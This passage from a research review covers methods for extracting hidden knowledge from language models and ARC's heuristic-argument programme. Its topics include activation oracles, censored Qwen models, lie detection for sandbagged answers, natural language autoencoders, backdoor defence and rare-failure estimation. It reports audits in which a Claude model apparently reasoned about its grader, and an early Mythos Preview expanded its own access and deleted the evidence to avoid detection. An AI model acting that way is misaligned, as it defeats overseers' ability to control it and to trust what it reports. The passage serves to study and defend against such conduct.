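In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) used these models to test a new kind of tool called an activation oracle. This is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in plain English. The team trained it on about a million examples of simpler tasks: answering questions about a model's instructions, classifying texts, and predicting the words just before or after a passage. They then gave it activations from the secret-keeping models, which it had not been trained on,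 and asked for the secret.

On Taboo, the oracle named the right word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of looking inside a model. On the coded instructions, it was right 59% of the time, compared with 52%. Its answers rarely indicate uncertainty, because nobody trained it to do that. The team also taught models facts about 100 fictional people and gave the oracle activations from a prompt containing only a name. When asked for details such as the person's favourite food, the oracle was right about 14% of the time for the open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5.

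An oracle can answer correctly without having read the model's knowledge. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle can reconstruct the original text from the activations and then answer from that text. The secret-keeping tests partly avoid this problem because the secret isn't in the prompt. Other work on these tools includes *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026), which describes a single decoder that can explain the activations of several models.

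An activation oracle looks much like the reporter in the ELK report, but Karvonen and colleagues do not cite the report, and they trace their method to earlier work on answering questions about activations. In April 2026, Anthropic announced a related technique in which a small add-on trains a model to describe behaviours it learned in fine-tuning. In all these experiments, somebody had chosen the secret and could check the answer. The secrets were simple enough to state in a word or a sentence.

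### A secret nobody planted for the test

Models trained to keep secrets for an experiment may not resemble models that conceal things for other reasons. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) therefore studies Chinese models whose developers trained them to avoid or misstate politically sensitive facts. When asked about the Tiananmen Square protests or the treatment of Uyghurs, Qwen3 models often give false answers but occasionally give true ones, which shows that they have the information.

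The team wrote 90 test questions and collected more than 1,500 true facts that a good answer might mention. They got the facts from an uncensored model and checked them with another model. Ten ordinary answers to each question from the smaller of two Qwen3 models included 26% of the facts. After some training on honesty in unrelated subjects, ten answers included 73%. The training data contained nothing about the censored topics, so the extra facts must have come from the model itself. More than a quarter of the facts still did not appear, and no technique stopped the false answers completely.

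Some of the best methods worked without asking the model to be honest. One filled the conversation with 16 earlier questions and answers. Another dropped the usual chat format and had the model continue a document in which an "Unbiased AI" was about to speak. Both also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1. They seem to work mainly by disrupting the model's tendency to conceal information, which is useful for an auditor but shows little about how to train a model to be honest.

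Letting the model write part of the user's message had been the best way to extract the secrets planted in Cywiński's models without looking inside them. On the Qwen3 models, it made the answers less honest than doing nothing. This is a clear reason not to judge methods only on planted secrets.

The same models were surprisingly good at spotting their own falsehoods when the team presented their answers as another system's, judging them nearly as well as an uncensored model did. But the results depended heavily on the wording. When the team asked the smaller model directly whether its last answer had contained anything inaccurate, it reported an inaccuracy more often after true answers than after false ones.

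Casademunt and colleagues don't cite the ELK report either. Their test is more natural than tests that use planted knowledge, but it is easier than ARC's problem in one important way, because anyone outside the censored setting can look up the answers.

### A lie detector built on recognition

Police in some countries use a test in which they show a suspect the true detail of a crime, such as the weapon, among several plausible alternatives, and look for a stronger reaction to the true one. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, applied the idea to multiple-choice questions. For each question in a training set that the model answers correctly, the method takes the activations at the correct option and subtracts the average of those at the wrong options. Averaging these differences gives a direction w. On a new question, each option j with activations xⱼ gets the score

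rⱼ = xⱼ · w,

and the option with the highest score is the one the model seems to recognise as correct.

Dingeto told eight models to give answers that contradicted what they knew. The method picked out the concealed answer from four options 70% to 87% of the time, depending on the model. On questions the models could not answer, it found the right option 28% to 40% of the time, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

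The method's accuracy varied with the kind of concealment. It was right 85% of the time on a Gemma model trained to answer wrongly unless its prompt contained a trigger. On a version trained to imitate a weaker model's mistakes, which is closer to how a clever model might sandbag, accuracy on the concealed answers was 63%.

An auditor also needs to know whether a wrong answer reflects concealment or ignorance. Dingeto compared the option a model recognised internally with the one it gave. On three models that withheld answers, this separated the two cases with an AUROC of 0.72, 0.89 and 0.85. Clues from the models' outward behaviour gave 0.65, 0.85 and 0.86, so the internal evidence was no better on the third model. Combining both kinds of evidence raised the scores for the second and third models to 0.93 and 0.90. When researchers removed knowledge from a model by "unlearning", recognition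 dropped to the level of questions it had never been able to answer, so the method can help check whether knowledge is gone or only hidden.

Errors at these rates matter most when concealment is rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of concealed answers and wrongly flags 10% of honest mistakes, and one wrong answer in 100 is concealed. Out of 10,000 wrong answers, the detector flags 90 concealed ones and 990 honest mistakes, so about 92% of its alarms are false. These detectors can also become less accurate when developers optimise a model against them.

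Dingeto builds on the work of Burns and Mallen, which links the test to the ELK report at least indirectly. The main version of the test needs a list of options that includes the right answer, and in ARC's hard cases people might not know enough to write one. For open questions, Dingeto takes the options from the model's own answers. The method normally finds the direction w using questions with known answers, but it can recover a similar direction without labels.

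### Describing activations in words

The newest tools have no questions or labels at all in their main stage of training. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two language models together. The first reads an activation h and writes a description of it in English. The second reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation, producing ĥ. Training rewards the pair for making the average of

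(h − ĥ)²

as small as possible. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, a plain-language account of the method, explains the reasoning. Nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so nobody can check a description directly, and an accurate reconstruction serves as the test of a good one.

ARC's contest had exposed a weakness in tests of this kind, because a reporter can pass useful information to a second model without telling the truth. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) raises the similar objection that a description may identify an activation without describing it. In a version of the method that Chalnev developed independently, the descriptions were specific enough to pick the right activation out of 1,000 in 95.7% of cases, but simple linear probes classified the same activations better than the descriptions did.

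*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the same point in its title. It also reports that joint training was unstable at first, so the developers began by teaching both models from summaries Claude had written of the text before each activation. A description may therefore sound sensible because it resembles a summary of the text, whatever the model was doing internally.

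In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested the method, which Mossing had helped develop, on tasks closer to an audit. To test for latent knowledge, they gave the small model Qwen3-8B texts and asked it to guess a blogger's age group, the period of a book or an essay writer's native language. They asked in 32 different ways, and for nearly all of them the model did better reading descriptions of its own activations than reading the text itself. Its activations apparently contained clues that it could not use when asked directly. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so this knowledge is latent only in weaker models.

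A second test was about why a model had made a mistake. Qwen answered 30 multiple-choice questions in which a black square marked the right option, followed by one in which it marked a wrong option. When Qwen got the last question wrong, another model had to decide from a description whether the square had misled it. The researchers could check this by removing the square and seeing whether Qwen's answer changed. Scores rose early in training, then levelled off, and improving the autoencoder's design did not help. The activations may contain little information about what Qwen would have done in other circumstances.

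After the first 100 rounds of training, the descriptions became less useful for identifying a book's period and for showing how the model had solved mathematics problems, although the reconstructions kept getting more accurate. This supports the critics, since it shows that descriptions can become less informative while reconstruction accuracy, which the training rewards, improves. Rewarding true statements for a short time at the end of training reduced the number of false ones, but rewarding them throughout made the descriptions vague.

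Anthropic uses the method to audit its models before release. Bazzani and Mossing report that during the training of Claude Opus 4.8, the method's descriptions showed the model apparently reasoning about how a grader would score it, although neither the prompt nor its answer mentioned grading. In another investigation, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to give itself more access to a computer system and then removed the evidence. According to the descriptions, the clean-up was an attempt to avoid detection.

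These audits are closer to the problem ARC posed than any of the benchmarks, because nobody had planted anything for the auditors to find. That also means nobody can calculate an error rate from them. The auditors could confirm from Mythos Preview's actions that it had removed the evidence, but they had no independent way to check the description of its motive.

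## What is a heuristic argument, and how was it meant to help?

Mechanistic anomaly detection compares the reason for a model's output with the reasons behind its outputs in trusted cases, so it needs a precise definition of a reason. When Filan interviewed Xu, he gave the example of an AI system that checks the date every day, behaves well until day 50 and then tries to take over. Xu replied that if its developers train it only up to day 40, a full explanation of its good behaviour in training has to include that the date check always gave the same result. On day 50 the check gives a different result, so the explanation no longer holds, and the developers can raise an alarm without knowing what the system is about to do.

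A mathematical proof is one candidate for an explanation, because a computer can check it and a short one often shows why something is true. In *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center discussed an attempt by Jason Gross and others to prove how accurate a small transformer was. One possible proof checks every input, which gives the exact accuracy but makes the proof very long. Another is very short but shows only that the accuracy is at least 0%. Between these extremes, proofs that used more of the network's structure were shorter or gave tighter guarantees.

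Hilton still thought proofs about large networks were unrealistic. A proof has to allow for every way the parts of a network might interact, including by accident, and assume the worst about each. For example, researchers who find a curve-detecting neuron that feeds a later one normally assume that no third neuron cancels its signal. A proof would have to show that none does. Proving that something has no hidden structure is generally very hard. Christiano and his colleagues suspected that many such statements are true but have no proof, in which case better theorem provers would not help.

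### Counting twin primes

A heuristic argument is a way to estimate a quantity by assuming that there is no hidden structure, then revising the estimate when someone points some out. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) stated the default as a rule that if nobody knows how two quantities X and Y are related, the average of XY is estimated as the average of X times the average of Y. Mathematicians already reasoned this way, and Terence Tao had described the rule in 2012, but there was no formal version that a computer could apply.

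The paper's main example is twin primes, pairs of prime numbers that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. A number close to x is prime with a probability of about 1/ln x, which is 1 in 20.7 for numbers near a billion. Take a million consecutive numbers there. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, the expected number of twin pairs is

1,000,000 × (1/20.7)² ≈ 2,330.

Someone then points out that every prime above 2 is odd. If x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which makes it twice as likely to be prime as a random number, so the estimate doubles to about 4,660. But half of all large primes leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, and for those x + 2 is a multiple of 3. This means x + 2 has a 1/2 chance of not being a multiple of 3, instead of the usual 2/3, so the estimate falls by a quarter to about 3,490. Similar corrections for 5, 7 and the other primes bring it to about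 3,070, 32% above the first guess.

Each correction replaces one assumption of independence with a known connection and leaves the rest of the argument unchanged. Some corrections overturn the conclusion. For pairs of primes that differ by one, the first estimate is also about 2,330, and the same reasoning implies that there are infinitely many such pairs. But one number in each pair must be even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3.

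Christiano and colleagues therefore distinguished two kinds of uncertainty. The first is that the real count of twin primes may differ from 3,070 by chance, typically by about 55. The second is that somebody may notice a new connection, which the estimate does not account for.

The method has a mixed but respectable record on famous problems. It wrongly predicts that a³ + b³ = c³ has solutions in positive whole numbers, unless it takes into account that any large solution would have to come from a smaller one. It correctly predicts that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has rare solutions, although Euler conjectured in 1769 that it had none. Mathematicians found some in 1988, the smallest with d = 422,481. The three researchers sampled Wikipedia's unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of them. They judged for themselves which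 arguments were convincing, and the method may work better in number theory than on neural networks.

### The heuristic estimator

A heuristic estimator, written G(X | π), takes a quantity X and a set of arguments π and always returns a best guess at the value of X. A proof checker, by contrast, accepts or rejects a proof of a given statement. The estimator does not search for arguments, so the quality of its guess depends on the ones it is given.

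*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no arguments, each digit is treated as equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 lowers it back to 90. After all 20 proofs, the estimate is 78, the exact sum.

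The first proof was valid but moved the estimate further from 78. No estimator can avoid this, and someone who presents only the high digits can push the estimate up on purpose. The 2022 paper therefore did not require every argument to improve the estimate. It asked for six other properties:

| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Constants | The estimate of a fixed number is that number. |
| Linearity | The estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y. |
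| Respect for proofs | If the arguments include a proof that X is at least 0, the estimate is not negative. |
| Irrelevant arguments | They leave the estimate unchanged. |
| Order and repetition | Neither affects the estimate. |
| Presumption of independence | If no argument connects X and Y, the estimate of XY is the product of their estimates. |

The paper identified no estimator with all six properties. One candidate takes the midpoint between the highest and lowest values that anyone has proved possible. This rule respects proofs but isn't linear. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, and nobody can prove anything more about them. Exactly one of the products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) equals 1, so they add up to 1. The midpoint rule estimates each product as 1/2, so its estimates add up to 2 instead of 1.

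### A circuit with three steps

A more promising candidate works through a calculation one step at a time, much as one might work through the layers of a network. Take two unrelated random inputs, z₁ and z₂, each normally distributed with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The circuit computes

1. a = z₁ + z₂
2. b = 1 + z₂
3. c = a × b

and the question is the average of c. The average of a is 0 and the average of b is 1. If a and b are independent, the average of c is 0 × 1 = 0.

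But a and b both contain z₂, so they tend to rise and fall together. Covariance measures this tendency:

Cov(a, b) = Cov(z₁, z₂) + Cov(z₂, z₂) = 0 + 1 = 1.

The average of a product is the product of the averages plus the covariance, so the average of c is 0 × 1 + 1 = 1, which is exactly right. In this method, called covariance propagation, an argument π lists the pairs whose covariance is worth tracking. G(c | π) is 0 when the list is empty and 1 when it contains the pairs that z₂ connects.

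If the circuit multiplies c by another quantity d, the method can only estimate the result, which depends on how a, b and d vary together. Covariances alone don't determine this, so covariance propagation assumes there is no three-way connection beyond what the pairs imply. A more general version, cumulant propagation, can track connections among three or more quantities, but it takes more computation.

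Both versions can produce impossible answers when they leave something out. Suppose X, Y and Z each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, X and Y have a covariance of 0.9, and so do Y and Z. Nobody has tracked the covariance of X and Z, so the method assumes it is 0. The estimated average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is then

1 + 4 + 1 − 3.6 − 3.6 + 0 = −1.2,

although a square can't be negative. This breaks respect for proofs.

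At least in its simplest form, rounding negative estimates up to zero breaks linearity and discards information the method had gained. A better fix is to guess that X and Z are related through Y, with a covariance of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which raises the estimate to 0.42. But for connections among larger groups of variables, Christiano and colleagues knew of no fix that avoided an exponential increase in computation.

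The 2024 paper added the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. For example, if its estimate is 90.5 after learning that the first digit is 5, its estimate of what it will believe after seeing the second digit should also be 90.5. An estimator could pass this test by using a special rule for questions about itself, so Christiano and colleagues also tried requiring that errors average out over many similar problems. They found that such estimators could be intractable to compute or give impossible answers, and concluded that this version was unlikely to succeed.

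### Scoring an explanation by surprise

Running a circuit on 1,000 random inputs often estimates its average output more reliably than any heuristic argument. But the result doesn't show why the circuit behaves as it does, and it would be the same if someone had scrambled the circuit's design without changing its outputs. Anomaly detection requires knowing that reason, so ARC also needed a way to tell good explanations from bad ones.

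In 2022, Christiano and his co-authors suggested scoring an explanation by its length and by how surprising the fact it explains remains, given the explanation. They knew that length was a crude measure, because some steps in an argument are more surprising than others. ARC later developed the idea into surprise accounting, which measures both parts in bits and treats the explanation with the lowest total as the best. One bit is the surprise of correctly calling a fair coin toss.

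Hilton's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. The inputs feed into a top half and a bottom half, and a final OR gate combines the two results. The circuit looks random, yet it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

| Explanation | Bits in the explanation | Bits of surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
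| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Every AND in one half also matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, each TRUE is as surprising as the result of a coin toss, which is one bit. Noting that the final gate is an OR takes one bit, but an OR gate outputs TRUE for three-quarters of random inputs, so the surprise of each TRUE falls to log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits. The pattern of NOT gates saves only slightly more bits than it takes to describe. Together with the pattern of AND and OR gates, however, it shows that the bottom half of the circuit always gives the opposite answer to the top half. One of the two must then be TRUE, so the final gate always outputs TRUE and no surprise remains.

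The final explanation is also a proof, but an explanation can score well without being one. If a network has memorised a list of facts, the list is an acceptable explanation unless another explanation takes fewer bits. The scores depend on what else might have happened. Noticing that the gate is OR takes one bit if the only alternative was AND, but four bits if it could have been any of the 16 two-input gates.

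The Alignment Research Center hoped to find explanations automatically by starting with a general template and using gradient descent to lower the total surprise while the network was training.

### The no-coincidence principle

That plan assumes there is an explanation to find. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, for example, mathematicians would expect somebody to discover why. In 1853 Chebyshev noticed that primes divided by 4 leave a remainder of 3 slightly more often than a remainder of 1, and mathematicians eventually found a heuristic explanation.

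The principle covers only coincidences that would be surprising even given how many possibilities there are. Hilton explained that if describing a possibility takes ten bits, about 1,000 possibilities are equally easy to describe. If each has a 1% chance of happening, around ten of them should happen for no reason.

In 2025, the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turned the idea into a conjecture about reversible circuits, in which every output comes from exactly one input. Each circuit takes 3n bits and returns 3n bits, and it has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

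For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit shuffles strings at random, each of these has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about 1,024 of them should do so. The chance that none does is roughly

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ),

or about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits do have the property, such as one that flips every bit, but they have it for an obvious reason.

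The conjecture is that there is a fast checking program that takes a circuit and a short piece of advice, and meets two conditions:

- For every circuit with property P, some advice makes the program accept.
- For 99% of random circuits, no advice makes it accept.

The advice serves as the heuristic argument. The program may sometimes accept a circuit that lacks the property, because the advice only has to make the property plausible. If the second condition required the program to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists think is false.

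ARC first considered a simpler property, that a circuit always outputs 1. A checker could test that with a few random inputs, without any explanation. Testing a few inputs doesn't establish property P, because inputs that violate P are rare even in an ordinary circuit.

To refute the conjecture, someone would have to show that every fast checker either misses a circuit with the property or accepts too many random ones. Neyman noted that such a proof would not have to produce a specific circuit that defeats the checker. Hilton added that ARC would have to abandon the conjecture if random reversible circuits did not behave like random shuffles in this respect, because the property would then be no great coincidence. If someone found a checker that worked by clever sampling, the conjecture would be true for an uninteresting reason, and ARC would want to restate it.

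There is little evidence for the conjecture. Neyman reported that in ARC's experiments with small circuits, the ones with the property had very obvious structure, but small circuits have little room for structure that is hard to see. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* offers a proof that, given one extra assumption, a slightly weaker version of the conjecture implies much stronger ones, but this helps only if the weaker version is true.

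ARC expects that the conjecture, if true, can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics. If the conjecture were false for a reason that mattered, ARC might lose confidence that neural networks can be explained and change direction. Even if the conjecture is true, it would show only that short explanations exist, and somebody would still have to find them.

### What ARC wanted the arguments for

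In anomaly detection, a heuristic argument would serve as the explanation of the trusted cases. Xu expected few false alarms if new cases come from the same source as the trusted ones, because after a million trusted cases, an unfamiliar but harmless mechanism should appear in only about one in a million new cases. But the source can change. A model trained only on dates before 2024 will be given an unfamiliar date on New Year's Day 2024, and a detector that raised an alarm at every harmless change would be useless. According to the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, nobody has yet turned the hope for anomaly detection into a precise conjecture, and it has mostly been set aside for now.

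The other use is low probability estimation, which asks how often a model will do something too rare to show up in tests. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, defined it formally. Let D be a distribution of inputs, M a model, and B a test that returns 1 if an output shows the behaviour in question. The task is to estimate efficiently

Pr[B(M(x)) = 1], for x drawn from D,

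even when this probability is too small to measure by random sampling. After 10,000 harmless outputs, a developer can't tell a one-in-a-million failure from a one-in-a-trillion failure. The difference matters if people use the model a billion times a day, or if an attacker goes looking for the inputs that trigger it.

The presumption of independence can be used to estimate how often an event happens, even if nobody has seen it. Suppose a model fails only when two internal signals are both unusually high, and each is high once in 1,000 inputs. In a sample of 10,000 inputs, each signal will be high about ten times, but the two will probably never be high together. If the signals are independent, the failure rate is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million.

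One of Wu and Hilton's methods uses this idea. It splits a model's final activations into two uncorrelated parts and recombines the parts from different inputs, so that n real samples give n² artificial ones. But uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other. If the two signals were never high on the same input, the recombined samples would contain failures that can't happen. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that the method tends to overestimate the probability of rare events, and blamed the independence assumption.

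In Wu and Hilton's tests on small transformers, the method outperformed ordinary sampling but usually did worse than methods that search for inputs causing the behaviour. Wu and Hilton still wanted to develop it, because a search fails if the dangerous inputs are too hard to find. Developers could also train a model to lower its estimated risk, even if they had never seen it fail. ARC later generalised the comparison with sampling into a conjecture, the matching sampling principle.

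## What happened to the heuristic-argument programme while its founder was in government?

ARC proposed the matching sampling principle in 2025, while Christiano was working for the US government. He had become head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in April 2024. According to NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* (2024), his job was to design and run tests of frontier models, the most capable AI systems, mainly for abilities that matter to national security. The job also included advising on how to run such tests and reduce the risks.

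Christiano's work in government had little to do with heuristic arguments. It was closer to an earlier project of his, a team at ARC that tested other organisations' models and later separated from ARC to become METR.

In 2025 the government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Christiano stayed on under the new administration and later became a senior technical adviser. He returned to ARC as executive director in August 2026, but still works at CAISI one day a week.

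In September 2026 he also joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He serves on its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety across OpenAI, and is a non-voting observer on the company's own board. At CAISI he now takes no part in anything concerning OpenAI or in any model evaluations, including the testing NIST first hired him to do. Christiano wrote that his appointment was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

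### How far had he left?

Jacob Hilton seems to have led ARC's research while Christiano was away. He announced many of its results and stayed on as vice-president of research when Christiano came back. But Christiano's name kept appearing on ARC's publications.

| Date | Subject | Was Christiano an author? |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Detecting backdoors | Yes |
| October 2024 | Heuristic estimators | Yes |
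| October 2024 | Rare outputs of language models | No |
| November 2025 | The matching sampling principle | No |
| January 2026 | Very small trained networks | No |
| May 2026 | Wide random networks | Yes, as joint senior author |
| May 2026 | Averages of random products | Yes |
| June 2026 | A public contest | Yes |

The two papers from 2024 that name him came out within about six months of his appointment, so he may have done his work on them before he left. His next papers came out in May 2026, three months before his official return, and the first lists him at ARC. Such research usually takes months, so he was probably working with ARC again by early 2026. His absence from the research therefore seems to have been shorter than the 28 months between his appointment and his return. But it included November 2025, when his colleagues published the principle that has guided ARC's work since.

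### Three papers from 2024

One of the three 2024 papers set out requirements for heuristic estimators, the algorithms that turn arguments into estimates. The other two dealt with possible uses for these estimators.

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and two colleagues studied a formal version of the backdoor problem that Christiano had recommended to other researchers in 2022. The attacker makes a program behave differently on one random input, the trigger, and the defender must decide whether a given input is the trigger.

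The defender can win if programs of that type are easy to learn from examples. The defender runs the program on random inputs, trains a fresh copy on the results, and compares the two on the suspicious input. The random inputs almost certainly missed the trigger, so the copy gives the normal answer where the altered program does not.

Christiano and his co-authors proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for programs in general. An attacker could scramble a program so thoroughly that reading its code would reveal no more than running it. Anyone trying to explain a neural network after training could face the same problem. The Alignment Research Center plans to get round it, according to its June 2026 research overview, by watching the network during training and recording each new piece of structure as it forms.

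In the paper on rare outputs, Hilton and Gabriel Wu found that searching for inputs that cause a behaviour usually worked better than recombining parts of a model's activations. The searches used importance sampling, which tests inputs that are likely to cause the behaviour and then corrects for that choice.

Suppose one input in a million causes a failure, and a developer draws inputs from an altered distribution that makes those inputs 10,000 times as common. About one test in 100 now fails. Counting each failure as 1/10,000 of a failure gives

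1/100 × 1/10,000 = 1/1,000,000,

which is the right answer. In 10,000 tests the developer can expect about 100 failures to work with, whereas ordinary sampling would probably find none.

### A standard to beat

Until 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had no agreed test of whether an estimate was good enough. Eric Neyman and five colleagues then proposed one in ARC's *Competing with sampling*, comparing each estimate with the result of running the network on random inputs.

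The intended use was to train models to avoid catastrophic outputs. If developers built a detector that labels each of a model's outputs as catastrophic or harmless, they could search for kinds of input that lead to catastrophes and train the model to avoid them. This requires an estimate of how often catastrophes happen, and random sampling is extremely slow if they are rare.

In ARC's example, the detector reports a catastrophe only if three conditions hold at once. Each holds for one input in a million, and someone who understands the model knows that the three are independent. Developers can then measure each condition separately, with roughly a million samples each, and multiply the results:

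10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

This takes about 3 million samples, or three thousandths of a second at a billion samples a second. Developers who did not know the structure would need about 10¹⁸ samples to expect one catastrophe, which would take about 32 years at the same rate.

The entire efficiency gain comes from knowing that the conditions are independent. If they had a common cause and always occurred together, the true rate would be one in a million, and the estimate would be too low by a factor of a trillion. This kind of estimator is therefore unsafe to rely on if its explanation is wrong.

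### The matching sampling principle

The principle is a conjecture about any family of networks with the same design. Let θ be a network's parameters, c a context and x a random input, so that the network's output is M(c, x). For each design, ARC conjectures, there is an estimator G that can estimate the average output over x. For every θ there is also an explanation π, not much longer than θ itself, that G can use. Given π and an error tolerance ε, G has to meet three conditions:

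1. It takes no more computation, up to a constant factor, than running the network on 1/ε² random inputs.
2. Its squared error, averaged over random contexts, is at most ε² times the average variance of the output, which is what 1/ε² samples would achieve.
3. It is mechanistic, meaning that it works out the answer from the network's structure.

For example, if the variance is 1 and ε is 0.01, G can use about as much computation as 10,000 runs of the network, and its typical error can be at most 0.01.

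ARC's first version of the principle had no context c, so π could simply contain the average output, and G could copy it without any analysis. Adding c prevents this, because G has to give good estimates for contexts drawn at random, and π is too short to list the answers for all of them.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but the Alignment Research Center gives an example. Suppose a network takes 20 bits as input, and a first look at its structure suggests an average output of 0. The estimator then runs 100 different inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampling method would conclude that the average is 1. A mechanistic estimator would return

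100 / 2²⁰ ≈ 0.0001,

because it has no reason yet to think that the other million or so inputs behave like the 100 it checked. If the network does always output 1, there should be an explanation for this, and the estimator may answer 1 only after it has been given that explanation.

ARC is worried about networks that behave well whenever someone is testing them. Such a network's behaviour on the inputs people have checked is a bad guide to its behaviour on the rest, which is the reason for a rule that seems perverse for an honest network. The rule makes the estimator useless without a good explanation, so the plan depends on finding one.

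### Why structure should be enough

Neyman and his colleagues argued for the principle with a circuit that takes 100 bits and outputs 0 or 1. A simple heuristic argument puts its average output at 0.5, but the true average is about 0.49. Detecting the difference by random sampling would take about 10,000 runs. With 2^100 possible inputs, a gap that large cannot be chance, so something about the circuit must cause it.

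Several gates might share an input, which makes their outputs rise and fall together. If the explanation includes this fact, the estimator can correct its answer without running the circuit. Or only the first ten bits might affect the output, and 49% of their 1,024 combinations might happen to give a 1. The explanation then needs to include only the fact that the other 90 bits don't matter. The estimator can run all 1,024 combinations and get the exact answer, with about a tenth of the work that sampling needs to detect an error.

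The second case also shows why ARC asks only that the estimator match sampling in general. If the estimator had time for 512 of the 1,024 combinations, it would have to guess the rest and would do only slightly better than sampling. ARC expects a much larger advantage in trained networks, because training gives them a lot of structure, but the principle itself does not guarantee any advantage.

It must also be possible to find the explanation. In another version of the principle, which ARC calls "train and explain", a second program follows the network's training and builds the explanation as it goes. This would roughly double the computation needed for training, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

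An explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, because only the estimator would use it. This differs considerably from eliciting latent knowledge, which aimed to get a model to answer people's questions truthfully. The new method would give people a number, such as the probability of a catastrophe, and developers would train the model to lower that probability.

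### Starting with problems that have no structure

ARC started with problems where everything is random and there is nothing to explain. In one of them, a program receives k random directions and has to estimate how often another random direction lies within 90 degrees of all of them. This is the same as asking how often all k neurons in a one-layer random network are active at once.

With two directions at right angles, the answer is 1/2 × 1/2 = 25%. If they are 80 degrees apart, the conditions overlap more, and the answer rises to 100/360, or about 28%. With many directions, there are too many overlaps to work out exactly. ARC's algorithm adds one direction at a time and, after each step, replaces its running result with a simpler formula that keeps the most useful information.

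In *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, Hilton, Robinson and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to other problems, including estimating how many ways there are to satisfy a random set of logical conditions such as "A or B or not C". They call this kind of algorithm a deduction–projection estimator, because each step deduces the next result exactly and then projects it onto something simpler. ARC knows the form of the conditions and how they are randomly drawn, so it can design the algorithm to keep the details most likely to matter for the conditions it has not yet processed.

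### The result on wide random networks

The main result came in May 2026. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), one of the simplest kinds of neural network. This Wu is Wilson Wu, not the Gabriel Wu of the 2024 paper. Each layer of an MLP takes weighted sums of the numbers it receives and applies a simple function to each sum. A common choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with 0.

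The weights are random, as they are before training. The algorithm receives one network's weights and must estimate that network's average output over normally distributed inputs with mean 0 and variance 1.

For a tiny network this is easy to do by hand. Suppose there are two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden neurons that compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Each total is normally distributed with a variance of 2. The average of ReLU for a normal variable with average 0 and standard deviation σ is σ/√(2π), so each neuron has an average of

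√2 / √(2π) ≈ 0.564.

If the output is twice the first neuron minus the second, its average can be calculated as 2 × 0.564 − 0.564 = 0.564 without running the network.

The next layer is harder because the outputs of ReLU are never negative and so are not normally distributed. Cumulant propagation, which Christiano and colleagues had introduced in 2022, approximates their distribution using statistics called cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Higher-order ones measure how a distribution differs from a normal one, for instance by being lopsided. The algorithm starts with the cumulants of the inputs and calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before, until it reaches the output.

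There are far too many cumulants to track them all, so the algorithm stops at some order K. For a fixed number of layers, the squared error shrinks in proportion to

1/nᴷ,

where n is the width, or number of neurons in a layer. With K = 3, doubling the width reduces the error by a factor of eight, once the network is wide enough.

The obvious version of the method does not achieve this. Two different neurons in a wide network are only weakly related, so the terms that the algorithm drops are small. But each neuron is strongly related to itself, and the resulting error does not shrink as the network widens. Wu and colleagues therefore treated those cases separately. When they tested the method without this correction and one other, the error stopped falling with width, as their theory had predicted.

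### The theorem and the measured gain

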